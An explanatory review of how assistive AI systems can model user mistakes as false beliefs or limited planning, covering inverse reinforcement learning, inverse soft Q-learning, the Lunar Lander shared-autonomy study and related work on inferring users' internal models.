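# Assistive AI and the causes of user mistakes: false beliefs, limited computation, and the help each calls for

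## Two causes of a mistake and three kinds of help

Assistive AI systems help people do what they have already set out to do. Some answer questions or give advice, and others share control, as when software corrects the commands an operator sends to a distant robot arm. To help well, such a system needs some account of why people make mistakes, and two accounts have each led to their own line of research. One is that people plan sensibly from false beliefs about how things work, and the other is that their beliefs are correct but they work out too few of the consequences. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) mention both lines of research in *More Than Irrational* and add faulty memory as another source of error.

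A user makes the same trip every day and can choose between two routes. The long route takes 14 minutes. The short route goes through a gate. If the gate is open, the trip takes 10 minutes, and if it is shut, the user has to go around and the trip takes 30. The gate is open one day in ten, so the short route averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 minutes, twice the time of the long route.

User A believes that the gate is open 95% of the time. A therefore expects the short route to take 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11 minutes on average, less than the other route's 14 minutes, and takes it. A's arithmetic is correct. User B knows that the gate is open only one day in ten, but B's planning stops before it reaches the gate. B compares 10 minutes of walking with 14 and also takes the short route. An observer sees both users make the same choice.

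### States, actions and look-ahead

Researchers mostly describe such choices with five terms. A state is the situation at one moment, here the user's position. An action is something the user can do in that state, such as setting off down the short route. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the user's action. For example, a user who sets off down the short route reaches an open gate with probability 0.1 and a shut one with probability 0.9. The reward is a number that scores each step, here minus one for every minute, and represents the user's goal. A policy is a rule that gives the user's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

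Planning means looking ahead from an action to its consequences, and from there to the consequences of whatever one would do next. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+V(s')\big],\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $T$ is the dynamics, $R$ the reward and $s'$ a possible next state. (Most papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the route example can do without.) This is the Bellman equation. A planner can solve it in rounds: one round takes in the immediate reward, each further round reaches a step further ahead, and after enough rounds the values settle. For the short route they settle at −28 and for the long route at −14.

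*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people with one part of the equation altered at a time. Distorting $T$ produces a person who misjudges how the world responds, for instance by overrating their control over chance events. Stopping after $h$ rounds produces a short-sighted person, who at $h=1$ considers only the immediate reward. Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice makes the errors random.

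That noisy choice has a standard form, softmax choice, also called the Boltzmann model. Better-looking actions are likelier, in proportion to the exponential of their estimated value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

At $\beta=0$ the user picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the user gets closer to always picking the best action. When $\beta$ is 0.1 per minute, even a well-informed user who plans to the end takes the short route on about one day in five.

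Softmax choice, the usual way to allow for human error, makes the probability of an action depend on the action's value but not on how hard that value is to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but heads for the blue star when the path to the orange one becomes harder to find. The best path to the orange star is no longer than before, so softmax choice predicts no change in behaviour, while a model that limits the agent's search does predict one.

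### A user in three parts

For the purposes of assistance, then, a user has a goal $R$, an internal model $\hat T$ (what the user takes to be true of how actions change the situation), and a planner with a budget $h$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q_h(s,a;R,\hat T)\big)$$

$Q_h$ is the value the user computes by looking ahead $h$ steps through $\hat T$ and using a rough guess for everything after that. User A has a false $\hat T$, in which the gate is open with probability 0.95, but has enough budget to look ahead to the end of the trip. User B has a true $\hat T$, but the budget runs out before the look-ahead reaches the gate, so the rough guess of 10 minutes determines B's choice. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) uses a similar guess. Its simulated agents plan a few steps at a time through a maze of locked doors, guided by a distance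 estimate that ignores the doors, and they sometimes use up their keys on the wrong door.

Designers of artificial agents make the same division. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the world model predicts and the planner chooses, and conflating the two makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from wrong dynamics or from wrong objectives or search. Research on human users has tended to study one part and hold the other fixed. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) let the user's internal model differ from the true dynamics but assume that the user plans almost perfectly within it. Jacob and colleagues vary the computational budget, but the agent in their mazes searches the maze as it really is. Neither approach models a user who has both false beliefs and limited computation.

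Most highly cited economics papers on why consumers lose money by not acting on available information similarly presume one mechanism and assume the others away, according to a review by Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), *Frictions or Mental Gaps*. The review separates frictions, such as the cost of searching or switching, from mental gaps, such as wrong prior beliefs or a relevant feature that is not "top of mind". A's wrong odds and B's unconsidered gate would both count as mental gaps, though the two users need different things from an assistant.

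### Reading goals from behaviour

An assistant often has to infer what the user wants as well. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding the reward under which a good planner would probably have taken the user's observed actions. The usual versions assume that the user knows the environment's true dynamics and departs from the best policy only through random noise.

This method quickly goes wrong when applied to A or B. Under the true dynamics, a user who wants to save time has no reason to take the short route day after day, so the method has to infer either that the user chooses almost at random or that the user likes something about the short route. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could produce worse estimates of the person's goals than doing no inference and keeping the prior, the probabilities the system started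 with. A model with the right type of bias and roughly the right strength did better than the noisy model. A biased person whom the system modelled correctly sometimes revealed more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. For example, a short-sighted driver's manoeuvres change with the speed the driver prefers, while a far-sighted driver merges the same way regardless.

The stated reason for simulating these people is that nobody has independent access to a real subject's true goal, so nobody can check the estimate against it. The results show how much a correct model of the user's error would help, but not how to get one.

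### False beliefs about the rule and about today

A is wrong about how the short route works in general. Another user might know the true odds but have heard, wrongly, that the gate is open this morning. A model of this user has to include whether the gate is open today as part of the state. The error is then a false belief about the present state, and the user's internal model is correct.

People can have false beliefs about how things work or about the current situation, and recent papers give many examples of both. Reddy and colleagues consider people who underestimate inertia and so misjudge what their control inputs will do. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a novice cook who microwaves a raw egg without knowing that a sealed, liquid-filled shell can explode. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot watches a man look for an apple where it no longer is.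 In *BASIS* (2026), a programmer sees an error message, concludes that a software package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so an agent that only follows the request will not solve the problem.

The difference matters to the assistant because correcting a concept lasts longer than correcting a belief about the current state. Once the cook understands about sealed shells, the same knowledge applies to whole potatoes and closed containers, but news of where the apple is goes out of date when someone moves it again. Hiranaka and colleagues object that much earlier work on modelling what users know treated every mismatch as uncertainty about the state, and so did not identify which concept the user had wrong. The boundary depends somewhat on how the modeller defines the state, since the gate's long-run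 odds can be treated as another hidden fact about it, but that choice doesn't change whether the error will recur.

Memory errors involve both causes. Zhu and colleagues model a user who knows the rules and chooses well given what they believe, but whose record of past observations decays, like someone who searches several unlikely rooms for a mislaid phone. The bad choice comes from a false belief about the present state, which in turn comes from a limit of the mind. Telling such a user where the phone is will work, but they will need to be told again when they forget.

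### Slips and misread goals

A person may also do something they never meant to do. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as performing an unintended action and gives an example close to the gate problem. Norman means to drive to the fish store, but the route is almost the same as his route home. He misses the one point where they diverge and arrives home without fish. A user who had decided on the long route could turn onto the short one in the same way, despite having accurate beliefs and a finished plan. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates slips from mistakes, in which a person does the wrong thing believing it to be right, because the remedies differ. Training is the main defence against mistakes but cannot eliminate slips, which better design can make less likely. HSE also warns that an error may not fit one category and may need several measures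 at once.

Alanqary and colleagues model slips separately, as a small probability that the agent takes an action other than the planned one. How long an error continues is therefore a clue to its cause. Someone who leaves the house without their keys probably slipped if they turn back after one step, but probably failed to plan if they turn back at the bus stop.

The last rival explanation is the most awkward, since the mistake may be the assistant's own. A user who takes the short route may want to go past the gate. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker who takes a needlessly long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct path because she knows that she would give in. She may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. Or her choices may just be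 noisy. The paper's program assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, and several combinations often remain plausible after a few observed actions.

Inferring a person's preferences depends as much on what they could see as on what they did. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a walker who passes two open restaurants, continues until a third comes into view, then turns round and eats at the first. If the third restaurant is closed, the walk suggests a strong preference for it, but if it is open, the same walk doesn't fit any strong ranking of the restaurants.

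A poor model of planning can also make an assistant infer the wrong goal. In one maze from Alanqary and colleagues, an agent wastes a key and can no longer reach the red gem it wants. The 18 human observers left after exclusions still named the red gem. The softmax model shifted probability towards a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. The sample is small and the researchers designed the mazes to contain such errors, but an assistant using that model would have started fetching the wrong gem.

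More data does not automatically settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a policy does not split uniquely into a planner and a reward, and that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. For example, taking the short route is a mistake for someone who wants to arrive early, but the best possible choice for someone with accurate beliefs and unlimited planning who wants to arrive late. Observing this choice on more mornings would not distinguish the two. That requires something besides the behaviour, such as an assumption that people prefer to save time, or a user's statement of where they are going and why.

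### Three kinds of help

An assistant can supply information, do the computation, or change the action. Here is what each kind of help looks like on an ordinary morning at the start of the two routes.

| Help | User A (false belief about the odds) | User B (planning stops before the gate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the fact: "The gate is open one day in ten." | Redoes the sum, gets 28 minutes, takes the long route. | Knew that already, and may count 10 minutes all the same. |
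| Give the worked-out comparison: "28 minutes on average against 14." | Has a figure of 11 that contradicts it, and may refuse the advice. | Gets the step that was missing and takes the long route. |
| Send the user down the long route. | Arrives in 14 minutes, still believing in the 95%. | Arrives in 14 minutes and will count 10 again tomorrow. |

The entries are the simple model's predictions, and real messages don't fit them as neatly. Telling B about the gate may make B think about it, so a reminder of a fact B already knew can help in the same way as the planner. A may take the comparison on trust, or may ask where the 28 came from and so learn the odds.

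Hiranaka and colleagues use "fixing the mind" to mean supplying information. Telling the cook to use a pot instead prevents one explosion but may not correct the false belief behind the mistake. An assistant can also supply information without words. In *Assisted Perception* (2020), the assistant alters what the user sees so that a user with a known perceptual bias estimates the present state accurately. It does this without knowing the user's task, and the user still decides what to do.

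When an assistant does the computation for the user, it gives a recommendation, which is a worked-out result or advised action that the user may refuse. The recommendation can be very small. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an assistant that knew how far an agent in a maze can search might need only to give a "targeted hint" at the start, such as to move right. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes an assistant that works entirely by making proposals to a user with limited ability to evaluate them, and uses each response as evidence about that user.

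A machine can change the user's action through shared autonomy or, more strongly, through an override. In shared autonomy, it combines the user's input with its own before acting. In an override, it carries out a different action from the one the user chose, without asking. The system of Reddy and colleagues uses shared autonomy. It estimates the user's internal model, infers which next state the user was trying to reach, and performs the action that leads there under the true dynamics.

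So a false belief does not always call for information. Reddy and colleagues diagnose one and respond by altering the control input, which makes sense when a spacecraft in a video game is about to hit the ground and there is no time to explain inertia. The robot in *MindHelper* stays silent while a false belief does no harm, but when the man cannot find the apple, it brings it to him from the refrigerator. The assistant in the simulations of Zhu and colleagues gives a hint to jog the user's memory when that is enough, and direct advice on what to do when the memory has decayed too far.

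The three kinds of help also differ in how much they depend on the assistant having the user's goal right. Suppose the user takes the short route to buy bread beside the gate. The fact about the gate takes up a moment of the user's attention, and the comparison takes up about as much, since the user can ignore it. If the assistant instead sends the user down the long route, the user arrives in 14 minutes without the bread.

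## Estimating a user's mistaken model of how actions work

User A takes the short route because A believes the gate is open 95% of the time. An assistant has to estimate this belief before acting on it, and it can do so only from A's choices. Recording the outcomes of A's trips would show how often the gate is actually open, because A's belief doesn't affect whether it is open.

### Comparing a list of possible beliefs

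The simplest estimator starts from a list of beliefs that the user might hold, works out how probable the user's actions would be under each one, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\hat T\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)\;\propto\;P(\hat T)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t;R,\hat T)$$

The prior $P(\hat T)$ measures how common each belief is, and $\pi$ is the softmax policy of a user who holds that belief. Suppose the only candidate beliefs are 10% and 95%, and $\beta$ is 0.1 per minute as before. A user takes the short route on about 20% of mornings if they believe 10%, and on about 57% if they believe 95%. Five short trips in a row multiply the odds of the false belief, 95%, by about 200. The calculation assumes that the user plans to the end of the trip, so it would give the same answer if B made the five trips.

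Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, used this method to find out what learners had misunderstood. In their lab experiment, 25 people learned to steer a simulated spaceship with buttons whose effects they had to discover. Each person entered six flight plans, each a full series of button presses meant to take the ship to a given place, and reported through menus what they thought each button did. The belief the model rated most probable matched the reported one in 73% of the flight plans. When the presses were ambiguous, the model tended to give the competing beliefs similar probabilities, which a single best guess would have hidden.

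Reported beliefs are not always available. The same researchers also modelled 127 students playing a microbe in an educational game, where they could only compare the inferred beliefs (how many mitochondria and chloroplasts the student thought a microbe needed) with scores on a later test. The beliefs predicted the scores, which is encouraging but much less direct evidence. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015) adds two lab experiments in which the method recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, by Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, applies the method to algebra, where the possible misunderstandings include rules such as simplifying 1 + 3x to 4x.

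A list of possible errors works for algebra because teachers know the usual ones. It works less well for someone steering a heavy machine, who may be wrong about inertia, engine power or both, and by any amount.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues replace the list with an adjustable model and search for the settings that best explain the user's actions. In the route example, suppose A takes the short route on 57% of mornings. At $\beta = 0.1$, a softmax chooser does this when it expects the short route to be 3 minutes faster. The long route takes 14 minutes, so A must expect the short one to take 11. Since A's goal is known, the only setting to adjust is $p$, the chance A assigns to the gate being open. The short route's expected time is then $30-20p$ minutes, and setting this to 11 gives $p=0.95$.

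With longer tasks nobody can solve for the belief by hand, because the value of each action depends on everything that might follow. The method, inverse soft Q-learning, begins with a version of the Bellman equation for a user who will go on choosing by softmax at every later step. For a task $i$ with known reward $R_i$,

$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big],\qquad V_i(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q_i(s,a)}$$

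and the user picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a\mid s)=e^{Q_i(s,a)-V_i(s)}$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $V_i$ is a soft maximum: it lies close to the value of the best action when that action stands out, and somewhat above it when several are about as good. There is no separate $\beta$, since multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect.

Only the rewards and the actions are known here. The internal model $\hat T$ is unknown, and so are the values $Q_i$. The method treats both as adjustable, with one set of parameters $\phi$ for the internal model and another set $\theta_i$ for the values in each task. What ties them together is the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the equation:

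$$\delta_i(s,a)=Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{\theta_i}(s')\big]$$

Ideally the fit would make the observed actions as probable as possible while keeping every Bellman error at zero. In practice it minimises a sum:

$$c(\theta,\phi)=-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\int_{s}\sum_a \delta_i(s,a)^2\,ds$$

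where $D_i$ holds the user's actions in task $i$. The first term is small when the values explain what the user did. The second is small when some internal model could have produced those values. Without the second term the fit could give a high value to every action the user took and leave the internal model untouched, and without the first it could ignore the user. The constant $\rho$ sets the balance. All tasks share the same $\hat T_\phi$, because the user takes one belief about the controls from task to task.

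Two shortcuts make this workable when states are continuous, such as positions and speeds. The program checks the Bellman error only at a sample of states that a random player visits, and it assumes a deterministic internal model, which predicts a single next state, so the expectation becomes a single term. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called the penalty method inefficient and unstable and noted that people do seem to take uncertainty into account. User A does, for instance, since the 95% in their belief is a probability. Another reviewer said the formula is more accurately described as a sum of two loss terms than as a constrained fit, because nothing guarantees that the errors reach zero.

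### Why one task is not enough

Suppose the program has watched the user do a single task, such as moving a marker to the top right corner of a grid. The user often pressed "left". The user may think "left" means "up", or that it sends the marker straight to that corner from anywhere. The second belief is absurd, but it is consistent with all the data.

Reddy and colleagues describe the extreme case as an internal model that always predicts the best next state for the task, regardless of the current state or the user's action. Strictly, a user who chooses by softmax and thinks every button is equally good would press at random, so the fit improves further if the model predicts the best next state only for the buttons the user pressed. Such a model can score almost perfectly while containing no information about the user's real beliefs.

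Observing the user on more tasks rules out absurd explanations, such as a belief that the "left" button always leads to the top right corner. That belief can't explain why the user's presses change when the target moves to the bottom left corner. A single set of beliefs has to explain the presses for every target.

The other remedy is a prior that keeps the internal model near the true dynamics, which the assistant has to know already. Reddy and colleagues call it the action intent prior:

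$$\hat T_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a^{\text{int}}}T(s'\mid s,a^{\text{int}})\,f_\phi(a^{\text{int}}\mid s,a)$$

A user who performs $a$ expects the result that some other action $a^{\text{int}}$ would really have, and $f_\phi$ gives the probability of each such mix-up. This prior allows for a user who presses "left" and expects to go up, because some button does go up, but not for one who expects to jump across the grid, because no button does that. It therefore excludes any belief in a result that no action can produce, even if the user sincerely holds it.

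### Tests on simulated users

With a simulated user, the experimenter chooses the false belief and can check the estimate against it. Reddy and colleagues first used a 7 by 7 grid with four movement buttons and 49 tasks, one for each possible target square. They simulated two users with false beliefs about the buttons. One believed the buttons were scrambled the same way everywhere, so that "left" might always mean down. The other believed the scrambling depended on location, with "left" meaning down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. Both planned almost perfectly given their beliefs.

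With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the method recovered the scrambling more accurately when it had more tasks. It recovered the scrambling far more easily for the user whose scrambling was the same everywhere. The action intent prior helped in some cases with this consistent scrambling, but its effect was mixed when the scrambling varied from place to place.

The second test comes closer to a real error, underestimating inertia. The simulated user had to steer a point to a target with arrow keys while believing that inertia does not exist. Each key press changed the point's velocity, so the point kept moving afterward, but the user believed that each press moved the point a fixed distance and that the point then stopped. As a result, the user steered the point back and forth around the target or out of the area altogether.

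The internal model had eight adjustable numbers, each between 0 and 1. The fit assigned 0 to the ones that carry velocity from one moment to the next, so the point stops by itself in the estimated model. It set the effect of a key on position to 1 and its effect on velocity to 0. In the true dynamics, all of these values were reversed. The program had thus inferred, from key presses alone, that the user thought the keys controlled velocity when they controlled acceleration.

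Both tests are easier than working with real users because the simulated users never learn from what they see. One of the NIPS reviewers asked about this in the grid test, since a person who watched the marker go down each time they pressed "left" would presumably notice.

### Acting on the belief

Once the assistant has an estimate of the internal model, it can help without knowing the user's goal. When the user performs an action $a^h_t$, the transfer rule selects the action whose real result comes closest to the next state that the user expected:

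$$a_t=\arg\min_{a}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat T_\phi(\cdot\mid s_t,a^h_t)\,\big\|\,T(\cdot\mid s_t,a)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how badly one probability distribution accounts for outcomes drawn from another, and is zero when the two are the same. On the grid, when the user presses "left" expecting to go down, the assistant presses whichever button actually leads down. With this help, the simulated user who ignored inertia tended to move directly to the target.

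(A builder has to handle one detail. If both models predict a single next state, the divergence is infinite unless the two states coincide exactly, so the rule needs some added spread or a plain distance between states.)

The rule needs known rewards only during training. It still applies when the user later has a goal the assistant has never seen, because it infers the user's intention one step at a time. For the same reason, it does not help a user who has a correct internal model but limited planning ability, since their action already produces the next state they expect.

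It does not help user A either. A takes the short route expecting to reach an open gate, and no available action leads to a gate that is open 95% of the time. The long route never reaches the gate, so the short route is the better match, and the assistant sends A down it. The rule corrects a false belief only when some other action would do what the user had in mind. That is often true of controls, where people mostly misjudge which input produces a given movement, but much less often true of plans.

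### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues then tried the method on people. Twelve participants, nine men and three women with an average age of 24, played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the training tasks. Each person practised for 9 to 18 attempts, then played 45 episodes without assistance and 45 with it. The order varied between participants so that improvement through practice would not favour one condition.

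The internal model was a version of the game's physics with seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and fitted a probability for each. Game speed mattered much more than the other six, so they also searched over it alone. The speed that best explained how people played was slower than the real one. The researchers take this to mean that players underestimated the forces on the craft, which fits how they kept hitting the ground. But a player who understood the physics and had too little time to react might play similarly.

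Assistance made a large difference to both the success rate and the crash rate. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each person's results under the two conditions, gave F(1,11) = 109.58 for the success rate and F(1,11) = 126.33 for the crash rate, with p < 0.0001 for both. The rates appear only in plots. With assistance, the spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players performed 84 actions per minute, compared with 18 without it, which let them switch between thrusters fast enough to keep the craft steady.

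Participants also rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with these mean scores:

| Statement about playing | Unassisted | Assisted | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyed it | 3.92 | 5.92 | < 0.001 |
| Improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | < 0.0001 |
| Did not crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < 0.001 |
| Did not fly out of bounds | 1.67 | 3.08 | < 0.05 |
| Did not run out of time | 5.17 | 6.17 | > 0.05 |
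| Landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| Understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 | < 0.05 |
| Intuitively understood the physics | 4.58 | 6.00 | < 0.01 |
| Actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > 0.05 |
| Intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < 0.01 |

The last two rows show that assisted players did not feel that the machine had taken over, even though it was replacing their inputs, and that they were much more likely to feel that it did what they meant. The row about physics is less reassuring, because the physics had not changed. Assistance made the game behave more like the one players believed they were playing, so they felt they understood it better, and nothing in the experience would have corrected that impression.

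This result shows that people can be wrong about the controls in a way that one shared correction largely makes up for, but not that the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's. Everybody received a shared correction, because the model that helped each participant came from the unassisted play of all the participants before them. Afterwards the researchers fitted a model to that person's own play and checked that it came out the same. This was a sensible design, since some people had to play with assistance first.

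Reddy and colleagues also did not compare their assistance with any other kind. A system that damped every player's inputs would have slowed the craft too and might have helped about as much, so the improvement alone is not evidence that the estimated belief was right. They acknowledge that nobody knows a real player's true internal model and treat the improvement as indirect evidence of accuracy. A NIPS reviewer suggested a useful extra test, having people do something different with the same craft, such as hovering. If the estimate captures what people believe about the controls, it should carry over to a new goal.

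### Estimators built on other evidence

Fitting a false internal model to behaviour predates this work. *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) studied a monkey moving a computer cursor by brain activity alone. The experimenter decides how the activity moves the cursor, so the true dynamics are known exactly, and the goals are known from the targets. The remaining difficulty is that the animal sees the cursor's position with a delay and has to predict where it is now, using whatever it believes about the interface. The method jointly estimates the internal model, the animal's successive predictions and the length of the delay.

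In a larger study with two monkeys, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) found delays of 100 and 133 milliseconds. They assumed that the animal always aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is, and looked for the internal model that made the recorded activity most consistent with that aim. The mismatch between this model and the real interface explained about 65% of the cursor's errors, 70% in one animal and 59% in the other. The monkeys succeeded on nearly 100% of trials. Trials in which the cursor wandered might have looked like inattention, but they contained activity that would have sent the cursor straight to the target if the interface had worked as the animal believed.

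Golub and colleagues also fitted the model to the cursor movements in the same data, without the recordings from individual neurons. This version explained essentially none of the errors, which were about as large under the fitted model as in reality, or larger. A skilled subject's remaining false belief could be detected only with the neural recordings. Behaviour was enough in Lunar Lander because the players were beginners whose error showed in every landing. Finding an experienced operator's small misconceptions from joystick data is probably harder. *Constraints on neural redundancy* applies the same estimator to separate the neural activity that an animal thinks will move the cursor from the activity that does.

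Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, went further and stopped assuming that the goal is known. They set out three unknowns: the reward, the agent's belief about the dynamics, and the true dynamics. The probability of a recorded trajectory is then

$$P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t;R,\hat T)\;T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

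in which the belief affects only the actions and the true dynamics affect only the outcomes. In their experiments, however, they assumed that the two are equal. The agent crossed a map made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. If the agent knows this, its detours around the forest are evidence that forest is hard to cross, even if nobody has ever seen it try. The method used that evidence to get better estimates from fewer demonstrations. For user A the same assumption would be a mistake, since it would count A's daily walk to the gate as evidence that the gate is usually open.

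Estimating the goal and the belief together leaves an old ambiguity, because someone who takes the short route may want to go past the gate. The route takes 28 minutes on average but A expects 11, so a person who knows the true odds will take it exactly as often as A does if walking past the gate is worth 17 minutes to them. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the same ambiguity in its mathematical analysis of large problems. Fitting the reward and the internal model together raises the estimated reward for what the user did and also shifts the internal model towards predicting good outcomes from those actions. Without some other constraint on the two, the data cannot distinguish a high reward from an overly optimistic belief.

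This is why Reddy and colleagues first learn the user's belief on tasks with known goals, and only then use it to infer goals. In the scrambled grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the user's goals but succeeded once it was given the learned internal model. One NIPS reviewer thought this comparison was unfair and wanted one with a method that learns beliefs and goals together. The published paper includes such a method, a variant of the algorithm by Herman and colleagues, which did better than random but much worse than learning the belief first. Learning the belief first did better because it used information that the joint method did not have.

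### Shared autonomy since 2018

The main correction to the Lunar Lander approach came from work on assistive devices. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, point out that the transfer rule attributes every poor command to a false internal model. They worked with the sip-and-puff, a straw through which people with severe motor impairments control a wheelchair or robot by breathing in or out, softly or hard. Someone may use the wrong breath because they misremember which one turns the machine, or they may intend a soft puff and produce a hard one. The second error is a slip, so changing the estimate of what the user believes can't describe it correctly.

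Their model has a separate term for each. If $a$ is the movement the user wants, $\phi_i$ the breath they intend and $\phi_m$ the breath the sensor measures, then

$$p(a\mid \phi_m)\;\propto\;p(a)\sum_{\phi_i}p(\phi_m\mid\phi_i)\,p(\phi_i\mid a)$$

where $p(\phi_i\mid a)$ is the user's internal model of the controls and $p(\phi_m\mid\phi_i)$ describes slips. They did not infer either term from ordinary use. To measure the internal model, they showed people a movement and asked which breath produces it. For the slips, they named a breath and asked the person to make it. The assistant steps in only if the inferred breath differs from the measured one and the model is fairly certain, and then either blocks the command or replaces it. In a study with ten people, this help reduced completion time, workload and frustration.

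Asking users what they think each control does is a good option when there are few controls, and it requires no assumption about how they plan. But it would be hard to ask somebody how much inertia they expect. The participants trained until they reached a minimum level of proficiency, so few of them can have had a badly wrong internal model when the assistance started. In the same paper's simulations, the advantage of assistance shrank as the simulated user's internal model became noisier.

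A mistaken model is harder to identify when a task is fast, because a user may know how a device behaves and still fail to correct for it in time. *Tool Compensation and User Strategy during Human-Robot Teleoperation* (2024) studied people tracking a target with the wrist through a remote-controlled device whose motors add their own dynamics between the hand and the task. People's ability to compensate for these dynamics fell significantly as the task became faster and harder. The paper notes that there is little research on how such dynamics affect the user's internal model.

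Much recent work on shared autonomy focuses on estimating the user's goal rather than the user's model of how actions work. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) use gaze and the movement of the robot arm to infer which object an operator is reaching for, and give the machine more or less control depending on how uncertain that inference is. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) train goal inference and the choice of assistance together. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot moves in a way that shows the user which goal it has inferred.

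The user model in *Legible Shared Autonomy* computes the probability of an action from the state and the goal, without separately representing what the user believes about the controls. If an operator misjudges inertia and overshoots a cup, the system may therefore treat the overshoot as evidence that they want the plate behind it. A builder could compute that probability using an estimate of the user's internal model, which would combine the two lines of work. A 2025 review, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, notes that methods of this kind are easy to interpret but only as good as their model of the user.

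Unlike the transfer rule, *FlashBack* (2025) treats the user's action as a good action plus random noise. It infers the user's short-term intention from the next state that a pretrained model predicts for that action. If the user presses "left" believing that it means down, *FlashBack* infers that they want to go left, whereas the transfer rule infers that they want to go down. The noise model works better for users who know the controls but have shaky hands, and it needs no training on the user's beliefs. Other user models include different sorts of false beliefs. *POPKI*, for example, infers what a person in a video prefers, knows and can see, which concerns the state of the scene. Hiranaka and colleagues (2026) look for the user's false concept in order to explain it to them.

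### What a builder has to check

The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that the user's reward is known. In a game the designer writes the score, but players may not care about it. The Lunar Lander reward penalises speed, so a player who enjoys coming in fast would appear to have a false belief about physics. One NIPS reviewer asked how to get people to pursue a prescribed reward in a real application. The practical answer is probably to collect the training data in short assigned tasks where success is obvious and users have little reason to pursue other goals.

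For the same reason, the estimated belief depends on how much randomness we assume in the user's choices. At $\beta = 0.1$, choosing the short route on 57% of mornings implied a belief of 95%. If the user is more consistent, with $\beta = 0.2$, the same choices imply a gap of 1.5 minutes and a belief of 87.5%.

The method also assumes that the user's internal model is stationary, meaning that it does not change while the assistant collects data or helps. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have had some practice with a machine and still find it unintuitive. It is less reasonable for beginners. *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models* describes people who control a cursor with body movements as building up an internal model through experience, so a record of their first hour mixes several different beliefs. Learning after the assistance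 starts is a worse problem. If the grid user finds out what "left" really does and begins to press it correctly, the assistant will keep translating it into "down", causing the errors it used to prevent. Regular periods of unassisted use would reveal this and let the assistant refit its estimate.

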